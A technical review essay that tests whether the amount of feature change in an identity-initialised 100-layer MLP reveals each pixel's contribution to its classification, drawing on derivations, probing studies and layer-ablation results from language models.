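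However, without clipping, the network would be linear even if its weights were far from the identity. The high training accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on clipping, but the weights need not have moved far. If the pixel values follow the Gaussian distribution that Kubota and colleagues assumed, about 3% of them, or 96 in a CIFAR-10 image, lie within 0.1 of a clipping limit (own calculation). Small edits can push some of these values over the limit in one image and not in another.

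The clipping could also take place in the class scores, without any change to the image. Suppose $W_{22}$ stays exactly at the identity and $W_{21}$ at zero. The scores still pass through hard-tanh at every layer before the last, and each layer can add a new linear function of the pixels to the clipped result. This is a nonlinear network with ten units per layer, and every layer receives the original image (own observation). How well such a network could fit CIFAR-10 is unknown. If it could fit the training images, a training accuracy of 1.0 would be no evidence that changes to the image coordinates had contributed to the fit.

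Training pushes the class scores in particular toward the limits of hard-tanh. The last layer uses softmax instead, so its scores are unbounded, but those at layer 99 lie between −1 and 1. If the last layer passed them on unchanged, the correct class would have a probability of at most 0.45, with its own score at 1 and the other nine at −1. A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 6.8 between the correct score and the others, rather than 2. Cross-entropy keeps falling as this gap grows, so training also pushes the last layer to widen it beyond what the scores at layer 99 allow.

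It can do this with tiny weights. In the Fashion-MNIST network, 784 readout weights of 0.01 whose signs match the pixel values would add about 3.4 to one score, and weights with the opposite signs would subtract the same amount from another (own calculations). A last layer could therefore look close to the identity in a picture and still provide most of the margin between the classes. The map isn't affected, since no later layer uses the image coordinates of layer 100, but the example shows that the size of individual entries is a poor guide to a layer's effect.

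### Accuracy should not depend on depth

After the first update, as derived earlier, accuracy should be the same at every depth. This prediction lasts much longer if the whole stack stays near the identity. If every readout block receives nearly the original image, and the errors in the class scores pass back through the layers nearly unchanged, all the blocks receive nearly the same gradient at every step. They then stay nearly equal, and (own derivation)

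$$z^\ell \approx \frac{\ell}{L}\,z^L.$$

At layer 30 of 100, each score would be 30% of its final value, and the order of the classes would already be final.

Neither random batches nor momentum changes this. All the blocks train on the same batch at each step, and blocks whose gradients have always been equal also have equal momentum. The equality of layers in linear networks, which Bartlett and colleagues proved for symmetric targets, is a strict version of the same effect. The symmetry-breaking that Pan and colleagues described for small batches is different, because it works by making the weight matrices asymmetric.

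The late rise in accuracy on Kubota and colleagues' poster departs from the prediction. Even if a constant offset in the intermediate scores explains the rise, later layers could remove that offset only by using different readout blocks, changing the image, or clipping the scores. However the rise comes about, the trained network no longer behaves like a hundred copies of one small classifier.

Small differences between layers are enough to cause the late rise, so we can't infer from it how far the weights have moved. Suppose the first 60 layers together lower the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by 0.5, and the last 40 raise it by 1.5 (an example not from the paper). The running decision is wrong at layer 60, but the final decision is right, with a lead of 1.0. On average, each layer in the first group lowers the lead by less than 0.01, and each layer in the second raises it by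 less than 0.04.

Such differences can also build up slowly. Once the readout blocks have jointly extracted whatever a linear classifier can get from the pixels, the gradient they share is close to zero. The remaining gradient differs between blocks and could make them diverge over some 1,500 passes through the data (own inference). The accuracy curves are therefore evidence against the linear picture of the network, but they don't show whether the features still correspond to the pixels.

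### Weights that barely move

The theory of lazy training gives another reason to expect small departures. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines lazy training as a model behaving like its linearisation around the starting weights, which keeps only effects proportional to the changes in the weights. The paper builds on proofs that very large networks can reach zero training loss while their weights hardly change. It shows that essentially any model can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor.

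The padded network meets the condition on the output exactly, because its class scores start at zero. But its design includes no large factor, so it is not automatically in the lazy regime.

Lazy training would in any case undermine the map. Before training, the readout blocks are zero and so are the scores. Changing $W_{11}$ or $W_{21}$ therefore has no effect until some readout block has changed, and changing $W_{22}$ affects the scores only through a later readout block. In the linearised network, only the readout blocks matter, so the network is again a linear classifier on pixels (own derivation, for unclipped pixels and $\sigma = 1$). Clipping the input's extreme values changes this classifier slightly, but it acts on each pixel separately. In a wide network with random starting weights, the linearisation is still a rich nonlinear function of the image, because random layers mix the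 pixels before each activation function. Starting from the identity removes this mixing. A lazily trained version of the 2021 network would therefore probably fail to fit CIFAR-10, and its accuracy would be flat across the layers. The actual network fit CIFAR-10, and its accuracy varied across the layers.

If all the learned weight changes shrink to a tenth of their size, the part of the scores that comes directly from the original pixels also shrinks to a tenth. The part that comes from the network's edits to the image shrinks to about a hundredth, because it requires both an edit and a readout weight that picks it up (own derivation). Smaller weight changes therefore make it safer to compare coordinate 300 with pixel 300, but they also reduce the edits' share in the decision. The map is useful only if the weights are close enough to the identity to preserve the pixels and far enough from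 it for the edits to affect the decision. The published pictures and curves do not establish that the 2021 networks were in this range.

### Limits on rank

Starting from the identity can also limit how training can change a weight matrix. Zhao and colleagues studied networks whose hidden layers are wider than the input. The obvious way to extend the identity to the first layer is to copy the input and set the extra coordinates to zero. They proved that in ReLU networks that start this way, the difference between each hidden matrix and the identity never has a rank higher than the input's dimension. The extra coordinates stay at zero, so the weights attached to them never receive a useful update. In a three-layer network for handwritten digits, the rank stayed within the predicted limit of 784 at every width they tried.

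The 2021 network also fills extra coordinates with zeros, but the limit on rank hardly matters there (own inference). The network has only ten more coordinates than the image has pixels, so even a strict limit would allow a rank of 784 out of 794. The extra coordinates also do not stay at zero, because the loss acts on them directly and the first update already feeds them through the readout blocks. The limit would become serious if someone made the hidden layers several times as wide as the image to improve accuracy.

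Zhao and colleagues' solution would make the map harder to read. They initialise the layer that widens the network with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 up to a scaling factor. This overcame the rank limit in a test with 2,048 hidden units, but it means each hidden coordinate starts as a mixture of all the pixels, with weights of equal size. The mixture is known, so one could reverse it before subtracting (own suggestion), but hard-tanh would already have clipped the mixed values rather than the pixels.

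In IDInit, Pan and colleagues avoid the mixing by placing a second identity matrix next to the first, so the extra coordinates hold more copies of the input. They prove that the rank can then exceed the limit. Exact copies would behave alike, so Pan and colleagues add random noise of about one millionth to the weights to let the copies diverge. This suits the 2021 idea better in a wide network, because every hidden coordinate starts as a recognisable pixel. However, a pixel with three copies would have three feature changes, and the measure would need a rule for combining them.

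Copies would be harmful in the ten score coordinates because they would set the class scores to the brightness of ten pixels before training. The network would then start out favoring some classes for reasons unrelated to clothing (own inference). The method needs those coordinates to start at zero.

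## Whether learned changes all serve to separate the classes

If the weights stay close enough to the identity for coordinate 300 to remain linked to pixel 300, the map shows how training changed the feature linked to each pixel. It shows contributions only if those changes help the classification. Kubota and colleagues rely on the general premise that neural networks gradually make their features more discriminative, but do not derive it for their own network. One can derive something close to it for weights that start at the identity, at least for a single training step.

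### What one training step adds to an image

For training image $n$, let $e_n$ be the vector of ten errors, which is one minus the probability for the correct class and minus the probability for each of the others. Near the identity and without clipping, an edit to the image at layer $k$ reaches the final scores through the readout blocks of all later layers. Their sum

$$S^k = \sum_{j=k+1}^{L} W_{12}^j$$

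has one row $s_c^k$ per class, and multiplying an edit by $S^k$ gives its effect on the final scores. The gradient step for $W_{22}$, the block that turns the old image into the new one, is then (own derivation, like the rest of this subsection)

$$\Delta W_{22}^k = \eta\sum_n (S^k)^\top e_n\,(x_n^{k-1})^\top.$$

If a new image reaches layer $k$ with features $x$, this step changes the layer's output by

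$$\Delta W_{22}^k\,x = \eta\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_c\,s_c^k, \qquad a_c=\sum_n e_{n,c}\,(x_n^{k-1}\cdot x).$$

The edit is a mixture of the later layers' readout rows. Each class's weight in the mixture, $a_c$, is the sum of the errors on all training images, with images that resemble the new one counting for more. The class patterns derived earlier for the second update are the special case in which all the probabilities are still near one tenth.

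This edit moves the final scores by $\eta S^k (S^k)^\top a$. The inner product of that movement with $a$ is $\eta\lVert (S^k)^\top a\rVert^2$, which is positive unless the edit is zero. The entries of $a$ sum to zero because every image's errors do, so a movement that raised all ten scores equally would have an inner product of zero with $a$. Every nonzero edit from this step therefore changes the differences between the scores, and the decision depends only on those differences. The same holds for the step on $W_{21}$, the block through which the scores alter the image.

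That case is about as favourable to the premise as possible, but the edit can still favour the wrong class. For example, the training images might be a shirt with errors of 0.6 for shirt and −0.6 for coat, and a coat with errors of 0.2 for coat and −0.2 for shirt. A new shirt has an inner product of 10 with the training shirt and 40 with the training coat, perhaps because it has long sleeves. Then $a_{\text{shirt}} = 6 - 8 = -2$ and $a_{\text{coat}} = -6 + 8 = 2$, so the step edits the new shirt towards coat. The edit contributes to the decision in the sense of path attribution, but it makes the two classes harder to tell apart.

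### What the derivation needs

The argument that learned changes all serve to separate the classes assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step all weights with a nonzero gradient move by almost the same amount. Pixels that barely affect the later layers then change as much as pixels that affect them strongly. For a single training image and Gaussian readout weights, the cosine between Adam's first change and the gradient-descent change is about 0.80, so about 36% of the squared length of Adam's change lies outside the gradient-descent direction (own calculation). The published account of the 2021 experiments does not name the optimiser.

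Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also invalidates the argument. If it left the diagonal entries of $W_{22}$ at 0.999 in every layer, the image's values at layer 40 would be 96% of the original, and the map would contain a faint negative of the input unrelated to any class (own calculation).

Hard-tanh is flat outside its range, so a clipped coordinate passes no error signal back. The weights into that coordinate are therefore trained only on the images in which it is unclipped, but the resulting edits apply to every image. On the displayed image, a later layer may clip the edited coordinate and cancel the edit's effect, but the map still shows the edit.

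Without clipping, the network is linear, and one can replace $S^k$ with the exact matrix of derivatives of the final scores with respect to the image at layer $k$. Even with large departures from the identity, a single step's edits then still lie in directions that later layers use. However, the edits no longer look like sums of readout rows, and the pixels may no longer correspond to their original positions.

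A more serious problem is that the readout weights change during training. A trained $W_{22}$ is the sum of many thousands of steps, each matched to the readout weights at that moment. If the readout direction later turns by 60 degrees, an old edit keeps only half its effect on the score. If it turns by 90 degrees, the edit has no effect, and gradient descent does not remove it because the loss no longer depends on it (own derivation). The final network can therefore contain edits that were useful at step 2,000 and have done nothing since. Ordinary weight decay would slowly erase such leftover edits between different pixels, but it also causes the shrinkage just described. How far the readout weights turned in the 2021 networks is unknown, because Kubota and colleagues left changes during learning to future work.

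### Evidence that classes separate with depth

For trained networks, the premise rests on experiments, mostly on architectures other than multilayer perceptrons. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to a ResNet-50, a residual network with 16 blocks that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probes' error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.76 after the seventh block and 0.31 after the last. The error rose at only one block, from 0.76 to 0.77.

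Some of that fall comes from how Alain and Bengio built the probes. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the whole image, which leaves 2,048 numbers at the last block but only three at the input (the average red, green and blue), too few for any classifier to do much with. But blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 channels, and the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across them. In a second network, Inception v3, every probe received 1,000 randomly chosen features whatever the size of the layer, and the error again fell almost steadily with depth. So the trend is probably real. Alain and Bengio were surprised that it was so regular, because the loss acts only on the last layer and separability in the middle layers arises "only as a by-product".

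Hangfeng He and Weijie Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, described a more exact regularity. They measure how much the classes overlap at a layer by

$$D = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their own class's mean, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. In trained networks, each layer multiplies $D$ by roughly the same factor. If $D$ falls from 100 to 1 over 20 layers, for example, the factor is about 0.79 (own arithmetic).

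This supports the premise for the network as a whole, and every layer seems to contribute. But it constrains feature change very little, because $D$ includes variation only along directions in which the class means differ. Ten classes give at most nine such directions, so a layer of 784 features has at least 775 others in which the features can move by any amount without affecting $D$, as long as the class means do not move apart there (own derivation). Scaling all the features up or down does not affect $D$ either.

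Deep linear networks show how the separation can arise, because one can calculate it by multiplying matrices. In the setting of *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), the mean feature of a class at layer $\ell$ is the product of the first $\ell$ weight matrices applied to the class's mean input. Suppose that every layer scales features by a factor $s$ along the directions in which class means differ and by a factor $r$ along all other directions. Each layer then multiplies the ratio of irrelevant variance to variance between class means by $(r/s)^2$ (own derivation). With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the ratio falls to a quarter of its value at each layer.

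Starting from the identity makes this much slower. Both factors begin at the same value, just above 1, and differ only by what training adds. If training doubles the class signal over 100 layers without affecting the rest of the image, the ratio falls to a quarter over the whole network instead of in one layer. A shirt that is still recognisable at layer 98 is consistent with this, and suggests that the 2021 network kept most of the variation irrelevant to the class. One therefore can't assume that results from networks that compress strongly apply to it.

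Research on residual networks comes closer to the 2021 argument. Jastrzebski and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, argued that residual blocks tend to move the features in the direction that lowers the loss. The reason is a first-order expansion. If a block adds a small change $\delta$ to the features $x$, then

$$E(x+\delta) \approx E(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla E(x),$$

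and training favours blocks for which the second term is negative. In a plain network near the identity, the per-layer change takes the place of $\delta$ (own inference), so the argument should carry over.

But the term depends only on the part of $\delta$ along the gradient. If the gradient has length 1, a change of 0.1 directly against it lowers the loss by about 0.1. Adding a sideways movement of 0.3 makes the whole change more than three times as long but leaves that reduction the same (own example). The convolutional networks of Lange and colleagues, described earlier, moved about that much sideways. Jastrzebski and colleagues also found that this kind of refinement happens mainly in the later blocks, while the first few build new features.

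The 2021 experiments include one direct check on the MLP, using the discriminability index. For images of a given class, the change in the image coordinates correlated more strongly with that class's summed readout weights than with those of other classes, and the gap widened towards the last layer. This is evidence that the changes carry class information, but it doesn't show that they carry little else. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would account for only 4% of the variance of the change across pixels (own calculation), and the published values appear only as curves. It is also unclear from the published account whether the images came from the training set, where memorised examples could raise the correlation.

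The two example images are probably not typical of what layer 40 does. At that layer, the map of the shirt emphasises the shoulders and sleeves, the map of the deer emphasises the face, and the correct class already has the highest running score in both cases. But accuracy over all images starts to rise only 20 or 30 layers later.

### Layers that work without result

A network can learn to classify even when many of its layers don't help to separate the classes. Alain and Bengio built an MLP with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each. It was too deep to train normally on handwritten digits, so they added a connection that carried the input past the first 64 layers. The network then learned, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through those 64 layers, although their weights were not zero.

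When layers start as the identity, unused layers hardly alter the image, so the map would correctly stay nearly blank across them (own inference). The 2021 design therefore prevents feature change in layers that training never reached from being mistaken for a contribution, but the same mistake is still possible for layers that training altered without helping to separate the classes.

Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that the early layers of sufficiently deep image classifiers make the classes linearly separable, while the later layers, called the tunnel, compress the features further but add little to accuracy. Tunnels complicate the contribution map because the features keep changing after decodable information has nearly stopped increasing.

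It is hard to say whether the 100-layer MLP contained a tunnel. The late rise in running accuracy suggests the opposite, that the useful changes came at the end. But running scores depend on what the readout blocks have collected so far, and a linear probe might find the image coordinates as separable at layer 20 as they ever become. Layers 20 to 60 would then be a tunnel that doesn't show up in the running scores (own inference), and the example maps come from the middle of it. The network's test accuracy was also about the same as that of a shallow, randomly initialised MLP, which suggests wasted depth. This comparison is loose because the shallow network comes from separate research, but it gives no sign that a hundred layers of edits help with new images.

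In *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025) links examples whose features lie close together at a layer, finds the connected groups and loops that the links form, and follows them into the next layer. One network, a plain MLP with layers of 21, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 units, separated normal from concerning fetal heart rate recordings, drawn from a dataset of 2,126. The groups and loops changed only within the first three layers. Paluzo-Hidalgo concluded that the network was larger than necessary and trained a smaller one with a single hidden layer of 32 units, which reached an accuracy of 0.96.

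This fits the idea of redundant later layers, but he gives no accuracy for the larger network, so a reader cannot tell whether the smaller one lost anything. Topology is also a coarse measure, because a layer can make classes easier to separate without changing their topology. For example, two interlocking crescents are two separate groups both before and after a layer pulls them apart so that a straight line fits between them (own example).

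His toy example shows that comparing layers by their appearance can miss a real change. A network with three hidden units learned to separate two concentric circles. The input and the hidden layer each have two prominent loops, so both loops seem to have survived. Following each loop individually shows that only one did, while the other vanished and a new one appeared. Starting from the identity should make such mistakes less likely for pixels.

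### Removing what does not matter

Some changes help without adding anything about the class. A network that recognises shirts has no use for the brightness of the background, and it may do better after suppressing it. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, a position article, provides terms for this. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the class and $F(X)$ the features, and let $H$ stand for entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The information that the features hold about the class is

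$$I(F(X);Y) = H(F(X)) - H(F(X)\mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid F(X)).$$

The term $H(F(X)\mid Y)$ is the irrelevant information left in the features, and $H(Y\mid F(X))$ is the relevant information missing from them. A good classifier keeps both small, and Armano treats reducing each as competing aims.

In this example (own example), four equally likely images each have two coordinates. The first is 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B, and the second, the background, is 0.5 or −0.5 regardless of class. The input contains all the information about the class and one bit of irrelevant information. A network that sets the background to zero removes the irrelevant bit and adds no information about the class. This change has length 0.5, five times the magnitude of the coordinate that identifies the class.

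Whether this change contributes to the decision depends on the later layers. Suppose they score an image for class A with a weight of 0.3 on the background and 1 on the other feature. A class A image with a dark background then scores $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$ and is misclassified as class B. With the background suppressed, it scores 0.1 and is classified correctly. If the weight on the background is zero, suppressing it makes no difference. By the gradient argument above, plain gradient descent changes the background only when its weight is nonzero, so under those ideal conditions even suppression contributes to the decision.

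However, the background would be the brightest area on the map. A viewer would naturally think that the network relied on the background, when it had learned to discount it.

Layers near the identity can remove the background only gradually. If each layer multiplies it by 0.97, about 30% remains at layer 40 and 5% at layer 100 (own calculation). Strictly speaking, this removes no information, because a later layer could restore the original by multiplying the remaining 5% by 20. A layer whose departure from identity has a stretch below 1 can always be inverted, so only clipping can destroy information in it (own derivation). But Armano assumes that all variables are discrete, so features must be sorted into bins. If the bins are 0.1 wide and one is centred on zero, the shrunken background values of 0.024 and −0.024 fall into the same bin, and the measured irrelevant information drops from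 one bit to zero.

Whether MLPs compress their features during training has long been disputed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that an MLP first fits its training data and then compresses its features. As Armano recounts, Saxe and colleagues replied that compression depends on the activation function, Goldfeld and colleagues did not observe it consistently, and Amjad and Geiger suggested that it may come from how researchers estimate information. The dispute has little bearing on whether suppressing variation can help a classifier, but it does make a measured loss of irrelevant information weak evidence that the layers have discarded anything.

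*Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons* found that networks that assign speech sounds to acoustic features warp the feature space selectively, in a way that accounts for the possible variation within each class. In such a network, two examples of the same sound may need quite different changes to end up in the same place, and the less typical example would need the larger change (own inference). The size of the change would then reflect how unusual the example was.

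### Changes that memorise

A network with a training accuracy of 1.0 has also fitted unusual images, including any with wrong labels. Late in training, a few such images can affect the weight updates more than all the others together, because the formula for a training step scales each image's contribution by its error. Suppose that 59,990 of Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training images have an error of only 0.0001 for their correct class, while the other ten have an error of 0.9. The errors of the large group add up to about 6 and those of the ten to 9 (own example).

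Those edits also affect images other than the ones that caused them. When a step changes one training image, it changes another image of the same length by the same amount times the cosine between them. For unrelated random images, the cosine is close to zero, so the other image barely changes. But two coats can easily have a cosine of 0.9. If one coat is labelled "shirt", a step that edits it towards shirt gives the other coat 90% of the same edit (own calculation).

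An edit made for a mislabelled coat increases the errors on correctly labelled coats, so their updates oppose it in later steps. The edit can survive if it depends on what distinguishes the mislabelled coat from the rest. If that coat's image has a cosine of 0.9 with one other coat, the part of it at right angles to the other is only about 44% as long as the whole image, so the weights must change about 2.3 times as much to produce the same edit through that part alone. With 60,000 images in 784 dimensions, there is generally no part of any image at right angles to all the others. A linear edit then can't affect one coat alone, so exact memorisation also has to rely on clipping (own derivation). Memorising therefore tends to move the weights away from the identity and the features towards their limits, and both make the map harder to trust.

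These changes contribute to the decision on the mislabelled coat, but they may also push a new coat slightly towards the wrong class and leave traces on its map. Linear probes might not reveal this, because a probe fitted and tested on the training images could show the classes separating steadily with depth even in a network that had done little more than memorise exceptions.

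## Whether a larger change has a larger effect on the decision

Even if every learned change helped to separate the classes, the brightest spots on the map would be the most important only if larger changes had larger effects on the class scores. This condition does not hold at all at the last layer of the 2021 network. Layer 100 computes both the final class scores and a last set of image coordinates from the features of layer 99. The decision depends only on the scores, so replacing all 784 image coordinates of layer 100 with random numbers would not change the classification of any image.

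### How many layers are left to use a change

The weights into those last image coordinates never receive a gradient, so without weight decay they keep their starting values (own derivation). Layer 100 only multiplies the image from layer 99 by 1.0008 and clips it, so the maps at the two layers look practically the same. Yet the changes at layer 99 still affect the decision through one block of readout weights, while those at layer 100 do not affect it.

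A change present at layer $\ell$ can affect the decision only through the readout weights of layers $\ell + 1$ to $L$. If all 100 readout blocks were equal and later layers passed the change on unaltered, a change present at layer 40 would have 60% of the effect it would have had if it had been in the image. At layer 90 it would have 10%, and at layer 99 it would have 1% (own calculation). The real readout blocks are probably not equal. Running accuracy rises late, so the last blocks may be stronger than the rest, and a change at layer 90 could keep more than 10% of its effect, although the effect must still reach zero by the last layer.

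Kubota and colleagues' discriminability index shows the opposite trend, with the correct class standing out more towards the output. They concluded that the map becomes more discriminative towards the last layer. That can be true in the sense that an observer could tell the class from the map more easily, even as fewer readout weights remain to use it.

The index could also rise even if later layers were no more discriminative than earlier ones. Suppose each layer adds the same class pattern to the image, plus independent noise ten times as strong. The correlation between the cumulative change and the pattern is then 0.10 after one layer, 0.53 after 40 and 0.70 after 98 (own calculation), because the pattern adds up while the noise partly cancels.

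The late maps include earlier edits that did affect the scores, but they add up all edits with equal weight, whereas the effect of an edit depends on the readout weights that come after it. Suppose layer 10 changes one pixel by 0.1 and layer 95 changes another by 0.3, and each pixel has a readout weight of 0.01 in every layer. The edit in layer 10 moves the score by 0.09 and the edit in layer 95 by 0.015 (own example). On the map at layer 99, the second pixel is three times as bright as the first, although its edit had a sixth of the effect.

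### A case in which size and effect agree

Within a single layer, the size of a change does give the right ranking under some conditions. As derived earlier, one step of plain gradient descent near the identity edits an image at layer $k$ by

$$v = \eta\,(S^k)^\top a,$$

where $S^k$ is the sum of the later readout blocks and $a$ holds one weight per class. The edit raises the weighted sum of scores $a \cdot z$. The part of this rise that comes from coordinate $i$ is the edit there times the coordinate's effect on the sum (own derivation):

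$$v_i\,\bigl[(S^k)^\top a\bigr]_i = \frac{v_i^2}{\eta}.$$

A coordinate that changes twice as much therefore contributes four times as much. The map understates the differences between coordinates but ranks them correctly. This is the best argument for equating the size of a change with its importance. It depends on the identity start, because otherwise the coordinates would not correspond to pixels.

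The result concerns $a \cdot z$, which mixes all the classes, but a viewer usually wants to know why the network chose one class over another. Suppose there are three classes (shirt, coat and boot) and an image resembles both a shirt and a coat, so that $a = (1, 0.9, -1.9)$. Pixel 1 has readout weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 for the three classes, and pixel 2 has 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The edits are proportional to 0.38 at pixel 1 and 0.01 at pixel 2 (own example). The edit at pixel 1 is 38 times as large, but it raises the shirt and coat scores equally, so only the edit at pixel 2 affects the choice between shirt and coat.

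The square rule also need not hold for the trained map, because $S^k$ and $a$ change from one step to the next.

### Unused directions and amplified changes

A larger change does not necessarily have a larger effect on the decision. A large change may lie in a direction that no later layer uses, and later layers may amplify a small change until it determines the class.

For any one image, a very small change affects the decision only through the differences between class scores, at most nine of which are independent. At least 775 of the 784 independent directions in which a Fashion-MNIST image can change therefore have no effect on the decision (own derivation). A change in a random direction would have only about 1% of its squared length in the other nine. Learned changes are not random, and a single gradient step stays within the directions that later layers use. However, optimisers such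 as Adam, and old edits that are no longer useful, can put some of the map outside those directions.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that unused directions and amplification together can make the amount of change completely misleading. The theorem concerns transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer keeps a feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and each block adds something to these vectors. The measure of change is one minus the cosine between a block's input and output, averaged over tokens, so a block that changes nothing scores zero.

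The theorem applies to any set of distinct texts with class labels and any positive number $\epsilon$, however small. For each such choice, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring block has a score of $\epsilon$. Removing that block makes the transformer mislabel every text.

The proof starts with a simple case that has three features and two classes. The first feature is the score for class 0, the second is the score for class 1, and the third does not affect the output. Every text starts at $(0, \delta, 0)$ and belongs to class 0.

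1. Block 1 adds a large number $M$ to the third feature, giving $(0, \delta, M)$.
2. Block 2 adds $\delta$ to the first feature, giving $(\delta, \delta, M)$.
3. Block 3 adds $M$ times the first feature to itself and removes $M$ from the third, giving $(\delta(M+1), \delta, 0)$.

The first feature is now the largest, so the answer is class 0. Without block 2, the first feature stays at zero, block 3 has nothing to amplify, and the answer is class 1. With $\delta = 1$ and $M = 100$, the scores of the three blocks are 0.99, 0.00005 and 0.99 (own calculation). Block 2's change is also the smallest in Euclidean length, with changes of 100, 1 and 141 for the three blocks. As printed, the weights for the first two blocks would also add a second copy of the existing features, but setting one weight matrix to zero gives the intended steps (own correction).

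For more classes and arbitrary labels, the construction stores each text's label in features that the output doesn't use. Block 2 copies the label to where the output can use it. Block 3 amplifies the copy and slightly raises the score of a wrong class, which wins only if block 2 is missing. The theorem shows that removing a block can change the decision however little the block changes the features. The network in the construction is artificial, so experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks behave this way.

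### Tests on trained language models

Hinostroza and colleagues removed one block at a time from three language models (Pythia, Mistral and OLMo) and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two blocks of each model as obvious outliers, which left 28 blocks per model and 840 combinations of block and dataset.

The correlation between a block's cosine score and the change in accuracy when it was removed was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The negative sign apparently means that removing blocks that changed the features more caused larger losses, as the claim would predict. But the relationship is weak, since the cosine score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the accuracy change (own calculation from the squared correlations).

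They also ranked the 28 blocks of each model by cosine score and by loss of accuracy. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, which is only slightly better than the 96.4% expected from a random ranking (own calculation). This figure overstates the disagreement because it counts any inexact match as wrong, and blocks with nearly equal losses can easily swap places. It is more useful to know that 53.6% of the ranks were wrong by a substantial amount.

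OLMo's layer 16 comes closest to the theorem. Its cosine score is very low, but removing the layer lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and to chance level on a set of hard school science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute the drop to later layers amplifying a small change.

The same change can have very different effects on different tasks. Removing OLMo's block 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on programming tasks. Removing Mistral's block 23 improved accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25%, so that block's changes had been lowering it. The cosine scores hardly varied between datasets, which partly explains the weak correlations, because a measure that is nearly constant across tasks cannot reflect effects that vary with the task (own observation). A clothing classifier has only one task, so its correlation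 could be higher.

The effect of a change also depends on which other layers are present. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Mistral's blocks, choosing the ones whose removal did the least harm to accuracy on the mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 0.22 when they chose all eight blocks at once, but was 0.44 when they measured the remaining blocks again after each removal. No measure of the size of a single layer's change could show this dependence.

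### Successes of measuring change

Engineers who shrink language models by removing whole layers often choose the layers with the smallest cosine change, and this often works. Chen and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of LLaMA2-7B this way and kept 88.45% of its average performance without retraining. But with the same method, the performance of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and LLaMA3.1-8B collapsed once the number of removed layers passed a certain point.

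Cosine change did well in Hinostroza and colleagues' own comparison. They removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B with several methods, each using one mixed set of examples for all eight tasks. The intact model scored 69.99 on average. Choosing layers by the accuracy lost on removal gave 65.04, and cosine change came second with 60.1. It did better than a gradient-based estimate of the loss from removal (56.06) and a measure of how well the model still predicted text without the layer (47.06), both of which are meant to measure the effect of removal directly. Cosine change took about nine minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy-based method.

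Retraining makes it hard to judge a pruning method by the performance of its pruned models. With a quarter of the layers removed, models pruned at random performed about as well after a short retraining as those pruned by other methods. The choice of layers mattered only with heavier pruning. With half the layers removed, the retrained models reached 42.2% of the possible improvement over chance when the layers were chosen using accuracy, 31.2% when they were chosen using cosine change, and 20.5% when they were chosen at random.

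Successful pruning supports the claim that the layers with the smallest changes are dispensable, but the contribution map is useful only if the largest changes, which it highlights, also matter to the decision (own argument). Those changes could lie in unused directions, and pruning would not reveal this because it keeps the layers with large changes.

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small hybrid models, which combine attention with more efficient ways of processing a sequence. For each layer, they measured the length of the change divided by the length of the input, then disabled the layer or one of its components and recorded the drop in accuracy on two sets of questions. Larger changes tended to go with larger drops in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.547 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.265 in Falcon-H1-0.5B.

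The Qwen result may depend heavily on one layer. The first layer changed its input by 1.98 times the input's length, compared with about 0.5 for the others, and removing it caused the second-largest drop in accuracy. Suppose the other 23 layers showed no correlation and their changes had a standard deviation of 0.2. If the first layer's drop in accuracy were three standard deviations above the average of the rest, that layer alone would produce a correlation of about 0.43 (own calculation). Hinostroza and colleagues excluded such layers, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

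Borobia and colleagues separately disabled two components in each Falcon block but measured the change only for the whole block, so each change value appears twice among the 72 points. The reported p-value of 0.025 was calculated as if all 72 points were independent. With 36 points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.12 (own calculation).

Borobia and colleagues also tried a measure that looks more relevant than the amount of change. They measured how much disabling a component altered the predictions given by the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly to the features of a middle layer, as if there were no further layers. This had practically no correlation with the drop in accuracy (−0.070 in Qwen and −0.005 in Falcon). Including the output weights does not help much if the measure leaves out what the later layers do.

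*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) also reports mixed results for pairs of layers. In all seven models tested, layers with more similar features interacted less, with correlations between similarity and interaction ranging from −0.66 to −0.19. But a layer with similar features or weak interactions was not always safe to remove, because a layer that interacts weakly in pairs can still take part in a stronger interaction among several layers.

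### From transformers to a plain MLP

Transformer blocks have the residual form $x + h(x)$ used in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, and a plain layer near the identity can take the same form. Unused directions and amplification require only that later layers give some directions more weight than others, as they do in any useful classifier, so both can occur without attention or skip connections.

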